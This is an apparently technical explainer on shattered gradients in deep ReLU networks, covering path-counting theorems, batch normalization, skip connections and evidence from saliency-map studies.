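Neighbouring points on the grid can't be typical pairs, at least in the first layers, where almost every unit has the same state for both. If all pairs were typical, the correlation between gradients would be the same at any distance. Each gradient would then be a shared component plus an unrelated remainder. The autocorrelation function subtracts the mean of the sequence, which removes the shared component, so the sequence would already look like white noise with one hidden layer. In the scalar experiment, it looks like brown noise. Theorem 1 explains why gradients at distant inputs are uncorrelated, but the loss of correlation between neighbours needs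 a separate argument.

Counting paths also works for nearby inputs. If a fraction p of each layer's active units differs between two inputs, the correlation between their gradients after L layers is (1 − p)ᴸ, because the inputs share the remaining 1 − p in each layer. For typical pairs of inputs, p is 50 per cent.

| Share differing in each layer | 10 layers | 24 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
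| 1% | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

These values illustrate how small differences compound. They do not come from the 2017 paper, and they assume that p is the same in every layer. In a wide random network without normalization, p falls with depth because the angle between the two signals shrinks. An angle of 0.02 radians gives p = 0.6 per cent in the first layer. If p stayed at that value, the correlation after 500 layers would be 0.04, whereas the earlier calculation with shrinking angles gave 0.11.

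Mean-centring seems to have the opposite effect. For the correlation between neighbours to fall below 0.05 in 24 layers, about 12 per cent of the active units must differ in an average layer. Hanin and Rolnick's counts for random networks, in which a line crosses about one region per unit, suggest far fewer. The 24-layer network has 4,800 units and the grid has 255 gaps, so one switch per unit would mean about 19 switches per gap, or less than one per layer. About 0.4 per cent of the active units would then differ, and neighbouring derivatives would have a correlation of about 0.9. The comparison is rough because their counts come from a different kind of network, but the difference is large enough that most of the switching in the 24-layer network probably comes from the centring and not from depth alone.

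### The test on CIFAR-10

Balduzzi and colleagues then looked for the same effect in convolutional networks given real images. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and built random networks with 2, 4, 10, 24 and 50 layers, with and without skip connections. All of them used batch normalization.

A random sample of photographs has no natural order, so an autocorrelation function is no use here. They instead computed the covariances between the gradients of 256 images and sorted the images by clustering their gradients in the two-layer network. In that network, blocks of images with similar gradients are visible. In the feedforward networks, the blocks quickly disappear with depth, even though the images stay in the same order. With skip connections, some of the structure remains at 50 layers.

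They measured this with the relative effective rank, which is the effective rank of the gradients divided by that of a random matrix of the same size. The division is necessary because even 256 random gradients have an effective rank below 256. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values, and a random 3,072 by 256 matrix has an effective rank of about 154, because some directions are larger than others by chance. A relative effective rank near 1 means the gradients have about as little in common as random vectors. Averaged over 30 batches, the relative effective rank rose much faster with depth in the networks without skip connections than in those with them.

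The average gradient of a batch also became shorter with depth, relative to the spread of the gradients in the batch. This is what one would expect if the gradients were becoming less correlated. If n gradients have the same length and every pair has correlation c, then the length of their average, as a fraction of the length of one gradient, is

√((1 + (n − 1)c)/n).

For a batch of 256 and the correlations in Theorem 1, the average gradient is 0.50 times as long as a single gradient at two layers, 0.26 times at four and 0.07 times at ten. This ratio can't fall much further, because the average of 256 uncorrelated gradients is still 1/16 (0.0625) times as long as one of them.

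Balduzzi and colleagues report using the cross-entropy loss for their results on real data. Unlike the gradient in the scalar network, the gradient of this loss depends on the image's label, so even in a linear network, a photograph of a cat and one of a truck would have different gradients. With ten equally common classes, nearly equal predicted probabilities, and unrelated class scores of similar size, a linear network would have an effective rank of about 9 instead of 1. The gradients for different classes would also largely cancel in the average. The labels are unlikely to explain the contrast between networks with and without skip connections, since every network in the comparison had the same kind of labels, but they do prevent the values from being converted directly into the correlations of Theorem 1.

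The CIFAR-10 test also compares different photographs, not near-identical copies of one photograph, so it supports the claim that gradients differ between inputs. The evidence in this line of work that gradients change locally comes from the scalar network.

### How shattering differs from vanishing and exploding gradients

Gradients shatter when their values at different inputs become unrelated, which can happen even if the gradient has an ordinary size at every input. Vanishing and exploding gradients, by contrast, are problems of size. Each layer may shrink or enlarge the gradient during backpropagation, so over many layers it can become too small or too large for training.

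Path counting shows that the size of the gradients is separate from their correlation across inputs. Halving the variance of the weights in Theorem 1, from 2/N to 1/N, reduces the variance of the gradient to 2⁻ᴸ, so the gradient vanishes. The covariance falls to 4⁻ᴸ, so the correlation, which is the ratio of covariance to variance, is still 2⁻ᴸ. Doubling the variance of the weights to 4/N makes the variance of the gradient explode as 2ᴸ, but the correlation is again 2⁻ᴸ. Rescaling the weights can therefore fix the size of the gradients but has no effect on their correlation. In a deep linear network, by contrast, the gradient may vanish or explode but is the same at every input.

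Shattered gradients can look like vanishing gradients during training if only the average gradient of each batch is recorded. Stochastic gradient descent follows this average, and the average of unrelated gradients is small even if each one is large.

Gradients can also explode and shatter in the same network. *The exploding gradient problem demystified* (2017) reports exploding gradients in several popular fully connected architectures, despite batch normalization. This doesn't contradict the 2⁻ᴸ correlation, because enlarging every gradient by the same factor leaves the correlation unchanged. But the constant variance in Theorem 1 applies to networks without such rescaling, while the theorem's assumption about co-active units fits networks with batch normalization, so one shouldn't expect a single feedforward network to match both halves of the theorem. *On the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural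 Networks* (Mehmeti-Göpel, 2024), a dissertation on what makes networks trainable, lists stable gradient sizes and unshattered gradients as separate conditions.

Even a constant variance doesn't guarantee a reasonable gradient size in a particular network, because the variance is an average over random draws of the weights. *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* treats vanishing and exploding gradients as large fluctuations in size around such an average.

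Balduzzi and colleagues argued that shattering makes training difficult because many optimization methods rely on nearby points having similar gradients. Momentum, for example, adds a fraction of the previous steps to the current one, which helps only if those steps pointed in a useful direction. Balduzzi and colleagues also tested the "looks linear" initialization, which lets training start without shattering.

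Gradient confusion is a related idea about the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights. Two training examples conflict if their weight gradients have a negative inner product, because a step that helps one then hurts the other. *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (2019) finds that extra width helps training by making the gradients of different examples closer to perpendicular, while extra depth hurts it by making them point in opposing directions. The correlation in Theorem 1 approaches zero but never becomes negative, so shattering alone would produce perpendicular gradients rather than opposing ones. One possible source of the conflict is the loss and its labels, which the theorem leaves out.

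### Does shattering persist during training?

The theorem requires independent weights with mean zero, and the first step of training breaks this condition. Updates change many weights in response to the same images, so the weights of different paths become correlated and the number of co-active paths no longer determines the covariance. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training but did not measure whether it did.

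Later work often applies the idea of shattered gradients to networks that are not random. For example, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, studied a trained weather-forecasting model and attributed visual noise in its gradient maps to the shattered gradients problem. The theorem does not cover trained models or the visual noise within a single map.

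No published study seems to have tracked the correlation between input gradients from initialization to the end of training. Studies have measured several related quantities, but the results don't all support the same conclusion.

The closest of these is the number of co-active paths. Yadav, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, call it the overlap kernel and compute it by multiplying together the numbers of co-active units in each layer. They trained a ReLU network with five layers of 16 units to predict a value that varies slowly along one half of a circle and quickly along the other. They compared the kernel at initialization, after 3 passes through the data and after 200.

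The kernel changed early in training. By the time the loss had fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, far more paths were active on the half where the target varied slowly, and this pattern changed little as the loss fell below 0.01. Yadav and colleagues found a similar imbalance in clothing images when they made the labels of some classes harder to learn. This suggests training shifts paths toward the simpler parts of the problem. But more active paths don't necessarily mean more correlated gradients, because the correlation depends on the share of active paths two inputs have in common. The kernel also leaves out the path weights, which are no longer random after training.

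*Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020) uses the same count and reports that in networks of ordinary width the active paths keep changing throughout training, which improves generalization. In the limit of extremely wide networks, each weight hardly moves and the active paths stay as they were at initialization, so any decrease in shattering would have to come from coordinated changes in the path weights.

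Mehmeti-Göpel found more direct evidence of smoothing by measuring how a network's output varies when its weights move along a random line and the input stays fixed. In a 50-layer ReLU network without skip connections, the output was rough at initialization, with much of its variation at high frequencies, especially when the line changed weights in the lower layers. The roughness had largely disappeared after only a few training steps. Changing the first layer's weights directly changes the signal that enters the next part of the network, so how roughly the output varies with the weights gives some indication of how roughly it varies with the input.

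The smoothing may be partly an artefact of scale, though. Mehmeti-Göpel pointed out that it is hard to tell whether the function has become smoother or the sampling distance has become too short. In networks with normalization layers, large gradients at the start of training quickly make the weights larger. A fixed-size change to the weights is then relatively smaller, so the output along the line looks smoother. Scaling up the weights in a normalized layer does not change the function the network computes, so this kind of smoothing would leave the input gradients as shattered as before.

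Counts of linear regions don't help much either. Hanin and Rolnick found that the number of activation regions stays roughly stable during training, even when the network has to learn corrupted or random data. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) found that the distance from data points to the nearest region border first increased and then decreased over 20 passes through the data. Neither result fits a simple decline in the density of borders, although other researchers saw a sudden drop in regions near the data very late in training, which does suggest a decline.

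The gradient can become steadier while the number of regions stays the same, if neighbouring regions come to have similar gradients. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) reports this increase in similarity in trained networks, and argues that counting regions is a fragile measure of how nonlinear a trained network is. However, the study compared models of different sizes, not stages in the training of one model.

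*Is Batch Norm unique?* (2020) measures correlations between gradients over time, by comparing the weight gradients of similar batches in a 26-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. It finds that most normalization methods avoid gradient confusion during the first 2,000 training steps. But the network has skip connections, which reduce shattering from the start, and the measured gradients are for weights near the output. The case in Theorem 1, a deep feedforward network whose input gradients start out almost unrelated, would need its own measurement.

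## What does batch normalization do to input gradients?

Theorem 1 assumes that, for a pair of inputs, a quarter of the units in each layer are active for both. Balduzzi and colleagues checked this by counting active units in random, fully connected networks with 100 ReLUs per layer, averaging over 100 networks. The average unit was active for half the inputs, with or without batch normalization. With batch normalization, units were active for both inputs in a quarter of the pairs at every depth, but without it, that share rose with depth.

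Although the average activity is one half, units differ greatly in how often they are on. In layer 50 of the feedforward network without batch normalization, units were either on or off for all inputs. If half of the units are always on and half always off, the average activity is still one half, but the co-active share is one half instead of one quarter. Such a layer is linear on those inputs. With batch normalization, most units were on for about half of the inputs, so the ReLUs made the layer nonlinear on them.

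Balduzzi and colleagues describe this as a more efficient use of the units that has a drawback. They plotted the state of every unit along a sequence of inputs. In the deep feedforward network with batch normalization, the plot looks like television static, because units keep the same state over shorter runs of inputs than they do without it.

### Without normalization, inputs become more alike

The climb in co-activation follows from the formula used earlier for small perturbations in very wide random ReLU networks, which holds at any angle. If two signals enter a layer without biases or normalization at an angle θ, their cosine similarity after it is

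ρ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ)·cos θ)/π.

This function is called the arc-cosine kernel. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) credits it to Cho and Saul.

As before, each layer multiplies the correlation between the two gradients by 1 − θ/π, the share of one input's active units that are also active for the other input.

For two perpendicular inputs, θ is π/2 in the first layer, a quarter of the units are co-active, and the correlation halves, as in Theorem 1. But because ReLU outputs are never negative, the cosine similarity between the two signals rises from 0 to 1/π, or 0.32, after that layer. The second layer therefore multiplies the correlation by 0.60 instead of 0.50, and the third by 0.66.

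| Hidden layers | Co-active units in the last layer | Gradient correlation | Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 37% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 41% | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| 24 | 45% | 0.005 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 50 | 47% | 0.0009 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The second column shows the climb that Balduzzi and colleagues saw. It approaches 50 per cent, the value for units that never switch.

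The correlation in the third column still falls towards zero, but more slowly than exponentially. Once the angle θ is small, each layer reduces it by about θ²/(3π), so after a large number of layers, L, θ is close to 3π/L. The next layer then multiplies the correlation by roughly 1 − 3/L, and the product of these factors falls in proportion to L⁻³. Doubling the depth of an already deep network therefore divides the correlation by about eight, whereas under Theorem 1 it squares the correlation, so 0.001 becomes 0.000001.

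Two photographs usually have a higher cosine similarity than perpendicular inputs, at least if their pixel values are all positive. A pair that starts with a cosine similarity of 0.78 is already as similar as a perpendicular pair would be after six layers, and its gradients still have a correlation of about 0.17 after ten layers. The exponential decay in Theorem 1 therefore requires something in each layer that stops the inputs from becoming more alike, and is not a general property of deep ReLU networks.

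The table assumes layers much wider than the network is deep. *On Bridging the Gap Between Mean Field and Finite Width* (Joudaki, Daneshmand and Bach, 2022) studies the errors in such infinite-width predictions when they are applied to finite-width networks. Without normalization, the errors build up from layer to layer at a rate that depends on the ratio of depth to width. The networks of Balduzzi and colleagues have 100 units per layer and up to 50 layers, so the last rows of the table are only a rough guide for them.

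With batch normalization, the error settles at a level that depends on the width and batch size but not the depth. Joudaki and colleagues proved this for ReLU and several other activation functions, assuming that the distribution of the signals converges to a single steady state at a constant rate. They conjectured that this assumption holds but did not prove it. Their theorem covers only the signals, not the gradients.

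### Centring pulls inputs apart

Batch normalization subtracts the batch mean, which removes the positive component that the outputs of a ReLU layer have in common. In a large batch of unrelated inputs, each ReLU layer raises the cosine similarity between the activations of two inputs from 0 to 1/π, and the centring in the next layer brings it back to 0.

Yang and colleagues proved that infinitely wide ReLU networks with batch normalization have a fixed point at which every pair of inputs in a batch of B has a cosine similarity of −1/(B − 1), and that small departures from it shrink with depth. The similarity is slightly below zero because centred signals must add up to zero. For a batch of 256 it is −0.004, which makes 24.9 per cent of the units co-active. This accounts for the quarter that Balduzzi and colleagues had counted two years earlier.

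The same subtraction also acts on two nearly identical inputs. If ρ′ is their cosine similarity after the ReLUs, then after centring it is

(ρ′ − 1/π)/(1 − 1/π).

The ReLUs hardly change a small angle between two inputs' signals, but centring increases it by a factor of √(π/(π − 1)), or about 1.21. Centring removes what the two signals share, so their difference makes up more of what is left. This repeats from layer to layer until the two signals are as unrelated as those of any other pair in the batch.

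In the earlier example, barely visible noise separated two inputs by an angle of 0.02 radians. Without normalization, this angle slowly shrinks with depth, but with batch normalization it grows to about 0.11 by the tenth layer and 0.9 by the twenty-fourth. The correlation between the gradients at the two inputs is the product of the factors 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle at each layer.

| Hidden layers | Without normalization | With batch normalization |
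|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 24 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.74 | about 10⁻⁸ |

These values come from combining the published formulas, not from an experiment. The calculation assumes very wide layers, a large batch of otherwise unrelated inputs, and batch statistics that are held fixed when taking the derivative. Images in a real batch have much in common, so the first few layers would behave differently.

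Still, the calculation largely explains why the gradient of the 24-layer network with one input was uncorrelated even between neighbouring grid points. That network used only mean-centring, which is the step that matters here because dividing every unit by roughly the same number does not change the angle between two signals.

Batch normalization affects two kinds of noise in random networks. It keeps unrelated inputs unrelated, so the correlation between their gradients halves with every layer. It also makes nearly identical inputs unrelated within a few dozen layers.

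### The gradient also grows with depth

Normalization holds the overall size of the signal constant, while small differences between inputs grow by a factor of 1.21 in each layer. The input gradient measures how much the output changes for a small change in the input, so it must also grow at this rate.

Yang and colleagues proved this result in a more general form. By their theorem, the squared length of the gradient in ReLU networks with large batches grows by a factor of π/(π − 1), or about 1.467, per layer. The length therefore grows by a factor of 1.21 per layer, or about 100 over 24 layers and 14,000 over 50. It grows faster with smaller batches. Their formula gives a factor of 1.23 per layer for a batch of 32 and 1.76 for a batch of 4.

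In a network without normalization, choosing the right variance for the weights can prevent this kind of explosion. That doesn't work here because batch normalization divides the variance out again. Yang and colleagues showed that no activation function avoids the problem, as long as the network settles into the symmetrical resting state described above. The growth is slowest for a linear activation function, where it disappears as the batch gets larger. To prove this, they treated the weights in the backward pass as an independent copy of those in the forward pass. The weights aren't actually independent, but simulations of 200 networks with 1,000 units per layer agreed closely with the predictions.

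Exploding gradients alone would not change how a saliency map looks if the map is scaled to a fixed brightness. But in these networks, gradients that explode also change rapidly between nearby inputs. The output stays within its usual range, so it can't rise for long at 14,000 times the usual slope, and the slope has to change direction within a very short distance.

In training mode, the batch is a further source of instability. Yang and colleagues showed this with a network that had batch normalization but no activation functions. They fed it two batches of 64 points that were identical except for one point. The correlation between the batches started close to 1 but fell quickly with depth, because the one differing point changed the mean and standard deviation used to normalize all the others.

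### Is explosion or shattering the obstacle to training?

In experiments by Yang and colleagues, ReLU networks with batch normalization and more than about 50 layers could not learn MNIST at any batch size. The researchers attributed this to exploding gradients, and the maximum depth at which networks could learn closely matched their predicted rate of explosion. Balduzzi and colleagues attributed the same kind of failure in deep feedforward networks to shattering.

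The remedies that Yang and colleagues tried do not show whether exploding or shattered gradients kept deep networks from training. One remedy was to increase β, the shift that batch normalization adds to each unit's value, so that most units are on most of the time and the network is closer to linear. This slowed the explosion and allowed deeper networks to train, but it also reduces shattering. With β = 2, a unit is on for about 98 per cent of inputs, and each layer preserves about 98 per cent of the gradient correlation between two unrelated inputs, compared with half for β = 0. After 24 layers, the correlation would be about 0.58 with β = 2 and 6 × 10⁻⁸ with β = 0.

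The explosion does not last long in networks that can train at all. Yang and colleagues found that the first update to the early layers' weights was so large that the new weights dwarfed the initial ones. Large weights in front of a batch normalization layer produce small weight gradients, so after this step the gradients were about the same size across many layers. In the deepest networks, the early layers' gradients then became vanishingly small. These findings concern gradients with respect to weights and hidden units, however, and scaling up the weights of a normalized layer does not affect the input gradient.

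In *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*, Meterez, Immer and colleagues (2023) later showed that networks can use batch normalization without exploding gradients. They replaced the usual independent random weights with random orthogonal matrices, which rotate a signal without stretching it. They proved that the expected logarithm of the gradient's length in these networks has an upper bound that does not depend on depth. The proof assumes linear activation functions, a batch size equal to the layer width, and a simplified normalization that does not subtract the mean. In their experiments, using standard batch normalization instead did not change the result.

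The limit also requires that no image in the batch is a combination of the others, and it weakens as a batch gets closer to violating this condition. When Meterez and colleagues put repeated CIFAR-10 images into a batch, the gradients exploded again. A batch that contains an image and an almost identical copy is close to this case, so the theorem gives only a weak guarantee about local change in training mode.

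For networks with nonlinear activation functions, Meterez and colleagues multiplied the input of each unit by a gain that decreased from layer to layer. Tanh and sin are almost linear near zero, so a smaller gain makes the layer more nearly linear. With this change, gradients stayed bounded in experiments, and networks with up to 1,000 layers could be trained. The method can't work for ReLUs, because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any positive gain α, so a smaller gain only scales the output and doesn't make the function more linear.

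### After training, the layer itself adds nothing

People usually compute saliency maps in evaluation mode, where the mean μ and standard deviation σ are fixed. With a learned scale γ and shift β, batch normalization turns a unit's value w·x + b into

γ(w·x + b − μ)/σ + β = (γw/σ)·x + γ(b − μ)/σ + β.

The right-hand side is a weighted sum with different weights and a different constant. For example, if w = (2, −1), b = 0, μ = 3, σ = 2, γ = 1 and β = 0.5, the normalized unit computes (2x₁ − x₂ − 3)/2 + 0.5, which equals x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 1. One can therefore delete the batch normalization layer and put the new weights and constant in the layer before it without changing the network's score or gradient at any input. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) merged the layers this way for one of the explanation methods they tested in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*.

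In evaluation mode, batch normalization is a fixed linear transformation plus a constant, even in residual networks where it directly follows a skip connection and cannot be merged into the preceding layer. Centring over a batch and dependence on other images therefore cannot contribute to the noise. If networks with batch normalization have noisier gradients, the cause must be the weights and thresholds they learned.

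Batch normalization could plausibly affect input gradients by placing the borders between a network's linear regions close to real images. A normalized ReLU switches where its value before normalization equals μ − βσ/γ. Training usually starts with β = 0, which puts the threshold at the unit's average value over the batch. Typical images then fall on both sides of it, and many of the borders pass close to real images. A network without normalization can have many units that never switch for any real image, so their borders would not show up in saliency maps. But training moves the thresholds in both kinds of network, and a network without normalization could in principle learn the same ones. Measurements are needed to determine whether the difference survives training.

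### Do trained networks with batch normalization have grainier maps?

The most direct test is a 2025 experiment by Mehrpanah and colleagues. They trained convolutional networks on Imagenette at 224 by 224 pixels, with and without batch normalization and with and without skip connections, and compared the spatial power spectra of the input gradients. Batch normalization generally increased the share of high frequencies, by an amount they call significant, while skip connections had only a slight effect. The networks with batch normalization had grainier gradients with both ReLUs and a smoothed version of the ReLU.

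Differences in gradient size can't explain this result, because Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced each gradient value with its rank within the map before computing the spectra. Multiplying every value in a map by 100 would therefore leave its spectrum unchanged. They also averaged the spectra over 1,000 images, so the result is unlikely to come from a few unusual images.

The experiment is also limited to a single dataset with ten classes, and it reports plotted curves without a figure for the size of the increase. Batch normalization can speed up learning or allow a different solution, and a network that fits its data more closely may rely more on fine detail for that reason alone. Aware of this problem, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a set validation accuracy in their main experiments to make networks comparable. They also point out that their finding agrees with other work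 in which batch normalization helped networks learn high-frequency information. If that explains the increase, the grain would reflect what the network had learned from the images rather than being left over from a random initialization.

The spectra measure only how grainy an input gradient is, whereas the theory for random networks predicts that gradients differ between inputs and change when an input changes slightly. The experiment therefore does not confirm the theory, although both suggest that batch normalization is a source of noise.

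*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) provides a second line of evidence by testing which parts of an image attribution methods highlight. Rao, Böhle and Schiele arranged four images of different classes in a two-by-two grid and used each method to identify the pixels that supported one of the classes. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the image of that class, so an evenly spread map scores 0.25. They used only images that the network classified with at least 99 per cent confidence, and computed 2,000 maps for each method.

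One of the methods was input × gradient, which multiplies each gradient entry by the corresponding pixel's value. At the pixel level it did poorly in every network, with positive values nearly as likely to fall on the wrong images as on the right one. Rao and colleagues then blurred the maps so that nearby positive and negative values could cancel. Blurring helped a great deal in VGG11, a plain convolutional network without batch normalization, and more blurring helped more. It did not bring the same improvement in ResNet18, which has batch normalization.

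These two networks differ in many ways, including skip connections. Rao and colleagues therefore repeated the test on VGG11 with batch normalization and again found no systematic benefit from blurring. In their extended 2023 study, they report the same pattern for the deeper VGG19, with and without batch normalization, and for ResNet152. The two VGG pairs are much better evidence than the comparison with ResNets because the networks in each pair have the same basic design.

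Rao and colleagues suggest that batch normalization effectively randomizes the signs of a layer's inputs by centring them around zero. Each contribution to the score is a weight times an input, so if the sign of the input is random, the sign of the contribution is too. The information about whether a feature counts for or against a class would then be in the constants that batch normalization adds.

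The first half of this argument is hard to accept as it stands. In standard VGG networks and ResNets, a ReLU comes between each batch normalization layer and the next convolution, so the inputs to that convolution are never negative. The second half, about the constants, fits the evidence better. Input × gradient leaves out what the constants contribute to the score. In the toy network from the beginning, 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the gradient at (0.52, 0.50) is (1, −5). The input × gradient values add up to 0.52 − 2.50 = −1.98, but the output is 0.02. The missing 2 comes from the constant in the second unit, and blurring the map can't restore it.

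Rao and colleagues' results with integrated gradients also support this reading. This method averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference image to the actual one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. The resulting values add up to the full change in the score, including any part that depends on the constants. Blurring these maps improved them about as much in ResNet18 as in VGG11. If batch normalization had simply scrambled the signs of the gradient, we would expect integrated gradients to suffer too, although averaging along the line may have removed some of the noise. The VGG comparison therefore shows that batch normalization can make input × gradient a worse guide to where the evidence lies, but it is weak evidence that the gradient itself is noisier.

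Gradients can be grainy without batch normalization. Mehrpanah and colleagues used networks without it in their main experiments, and ReLUs still produced grainy gradients. Jiang and Chen found that the gradients of ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B were about as grainy as those of the standard ResNet-50. Those two models use layer normalization, which rescales each image separately rather than across a batch. However, they differ from ResNet-50 in too many other ways to show how removing batch normalization would affect a ResNet.

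## How do skip connections keep gradients at different inputs alike?

In a layer that computes x + F(x), part of the gradient bypasses the residual branch F and its ReLUs. The larger this part is, the more the gradients at two inputs have in common.

Balduzzi and colleagues worked this out for a simplified layer,

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + W·ReLU(xₗ₋₁),

with the same random weights as in Theorem 1 and again a quarter of the units on for both inputs. Path counting works as before, except that a path can now skip any layer. Each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by 1 + 1, where the first 1 comes from paths that skip the layer and the second from paths through its ReLUs. It multiplies the covariance by 1 + ½, because both inputs can use the skip connection but only half of the active paths through the ReLUs are co-active. After L layers the variance is 2ᴸ, the covariance is (3/2)ᴸ, and the correlation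 is (3/4)ᴸ. This is their Theorem 2.

Skip connections alone therefore slow the decay in correlation between gradients at different inputs, but the decay is still exponential with depth. A 24-layer residual network has a correlation of 0.001, the same as a 10-layer feedforward network. This roughly agrees with earlier work, cited in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (De and Smith, 2020), which found that skip connections alone about double the depth at which a network can still learn.

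Dividing each layer's output by √2 keeps the variance at 1 instead of 2ᴸ, but the correlation is still (3/4)ᴸ.

All of these results follow from one rule. If a fraction φ of the variance in a layer's output comes from its branch, the layer multiplies the gradient correlation by 1 − φ/2. This factor is ½ in a feedforward network, where φ is 1, and ¾ in Theorem 2, where φ is ½. Gradients stay alike in a very deep network only if φ is small in most layers.

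Theorem 2 describes networks without batch normalization, where the assumption about co-active units is weakest. *Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (Zhang, Botev and Martens, 2022) gives the similarity of two signals after a residual layer without normalization as the average of their similarity before the layer and their similarity after the branch, weighted by the skip connection's and the branch's shares of the variance. With equal shares and perpendicular inputs, the signals grow more alike from layer to layer, and the gradient correlation after ten layers is about 0.14 instead of the 0.06 in Theorem 2. As the depth L grows, the correlation eventually falls as L⁻³, as it does without skip connections.

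### Batch normalization shrinks the branch

In many residual networks, batch normalization is applied at the start of each residual branch but not to the skip connection. Suppose the signal entering the first layer has variance 1. Each branch normalizes its input, so it adds about 1 to the variance, and the signal reaching layer l has variance of about l. Batch normalization in that layer therefore divides the signal by about √l. As a result, branches in deeper layers contribute less relative to the skip connection.

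The variance of the gradient is now the product of the factors 1 + 1/l for l from 1 to L − 1, or 2 × 3/2 × 4/3 and so on, which equals L. The covariance is the product of the factors 1 + 1/(2l), which is about 1.13·√L. The correlation is therefore about 1.13/√L, which is the main case of Theorem 3. Quadrupling the depth thus only halves the correlation.

Some networks also multiply each branch by a constant β, usually between 0.1 and 0.3, to make training more stable. Each branch then adds β² to the variance, and the branch's contribution relative to the skip connection is

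sₗ = β²/(1 + β²(l − 1)).

The correlation is the product of (1 + sₗ/2)/(1 + sₗ) over the same layers. It is close to 1/√(1 + β²(L − 1)).

| Layers | No skips | Skips, no normalization | Skips and batch norm, β = 1 | Skips and batch norm, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| 24 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.11 | 0.71 |

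For 100 layers, the simpler square-root formula gives 0.71 for β = 0.1 and 0.10 for β = 1. Balduzzi and colleagues quote nearly the same values, 0.7 and 0.1, but the approximation printed in their theorem, 1/(β√L), is accurate only when β²L is much larger than 1. For β = 0.1 and 100 layers, it gives 1, which would mean that no correlation had been lost, and for fewer layers it exceeds 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

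The experiments broadly agree with the theory. In the small networks with one input, the derivatives of a 50-layer residual network at nearby points are still somewhat correlated, and with β = 0.1 their autocorrelation resembles that of brown noise. On CIFAR-10, a smaller β slowed the rise in relative effective rank. Some of the most striking plots, including the CIFAR-10 covariances at 50 layers, come from networks with β = 0.1, so they show a larger benefit than skip connections and batch normalization give without branch scaling.

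Standard ResNets also differ from the simplified layer in important ways. Their branches contain two or three ReLUs, so fewer of the paths through them are co-active. When such a network reduces the resolution of its feature maps, it replaces the plain skip connection with a learned layer, which resets the variance to a low value. The same path counting gives a correlation of about 0.0002 at initialization for the version of ResNet-50 in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (Martens, Ballard and colleagues, 2021). That is far above the value for a feedforward network of the same depth, but far below the 0.16 in the table.

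### Nearly identical inputs

The theorems concern typical pairs of inputs, which are not close together. For nearly identical inputs, we can repeat the earlier calculation for very wide networks with batch normalization. Without skip connections, two inputs 0.02 radians apart had a gradient correlation of about 10⁻⁸ after 50 layers. Adding skip connections with β = 1 raises this to about 0.96.

The difference arises because centring acts only on the branch. Centring still increases the angle between the two signals, but each branch adds only a little to a signal that has hardly changed. Over 50 layers the angle only doubles, to about 0.04 radians.

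The gradient also grows much less. By Theorem 3, its length grows as √L, or about sevenfold over 50 layers, compared with 14,000-fold in the feedforward network. The theorem leaves out centring, which would make the growth somewhat faster. In random networks with batch normalization, skip connections thus greatly reduce how much the gradient differs between inputs, whether the inputs are far apart or close together.

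### Residual networks as collections of short paths

A year before the work on shattering, *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) also described skip connections in terms of paths, but at the level of whole branches. A network with n residual branches contains 2ⁿ paths from input to output, since each branch can be used or skipped. With 54 branches, the average path uses 27 of them, and more than 95 per cent of paths use between 19 and 35.

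Long routes, which pass through many branches, contribute little to the gradient. Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer network with 54 branches, picked k branches at random, and sent the gradient backwards through only those branches, using the skip connection everywhere else. The magnitude of the gradient that reached the input fell roughly exponentially with k. They multiplied this magnitude by the number of routes that use k branches and concluded that nearly all of the gradient comes from routes with 5 to 17 branches, which make up 0.45 per cent of all routes.

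That multiplication assumes that the gradients from different routes point the same way. If they are uncorrelated, as in a random network, their sum grows only with the square root of their number, which gives shorter routes a larger share of the total. With the published figures, the peak would move from routes with about 11 branches to routes with 3 or 4. Theorem 3 gives a similar number for a random network with 54 equal layers. Layer l's branch accounts for 1/(l + 1) of the variance, and these fractions add up to an average of 3.6 branches per route. The agreement may be partly luck, since the measurements come from a trained network with downsampling.

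Short routes also explain why gradients at different inputs stay alike. If each branch has one ReLU layer, the gradient along a route through k branches keeps a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of its correlation between two typical inputs. When most of a network's gradient comes from routes through three or four branches, its correlation between inputs is therefore similar to that of a feedforward network with three or four layers.

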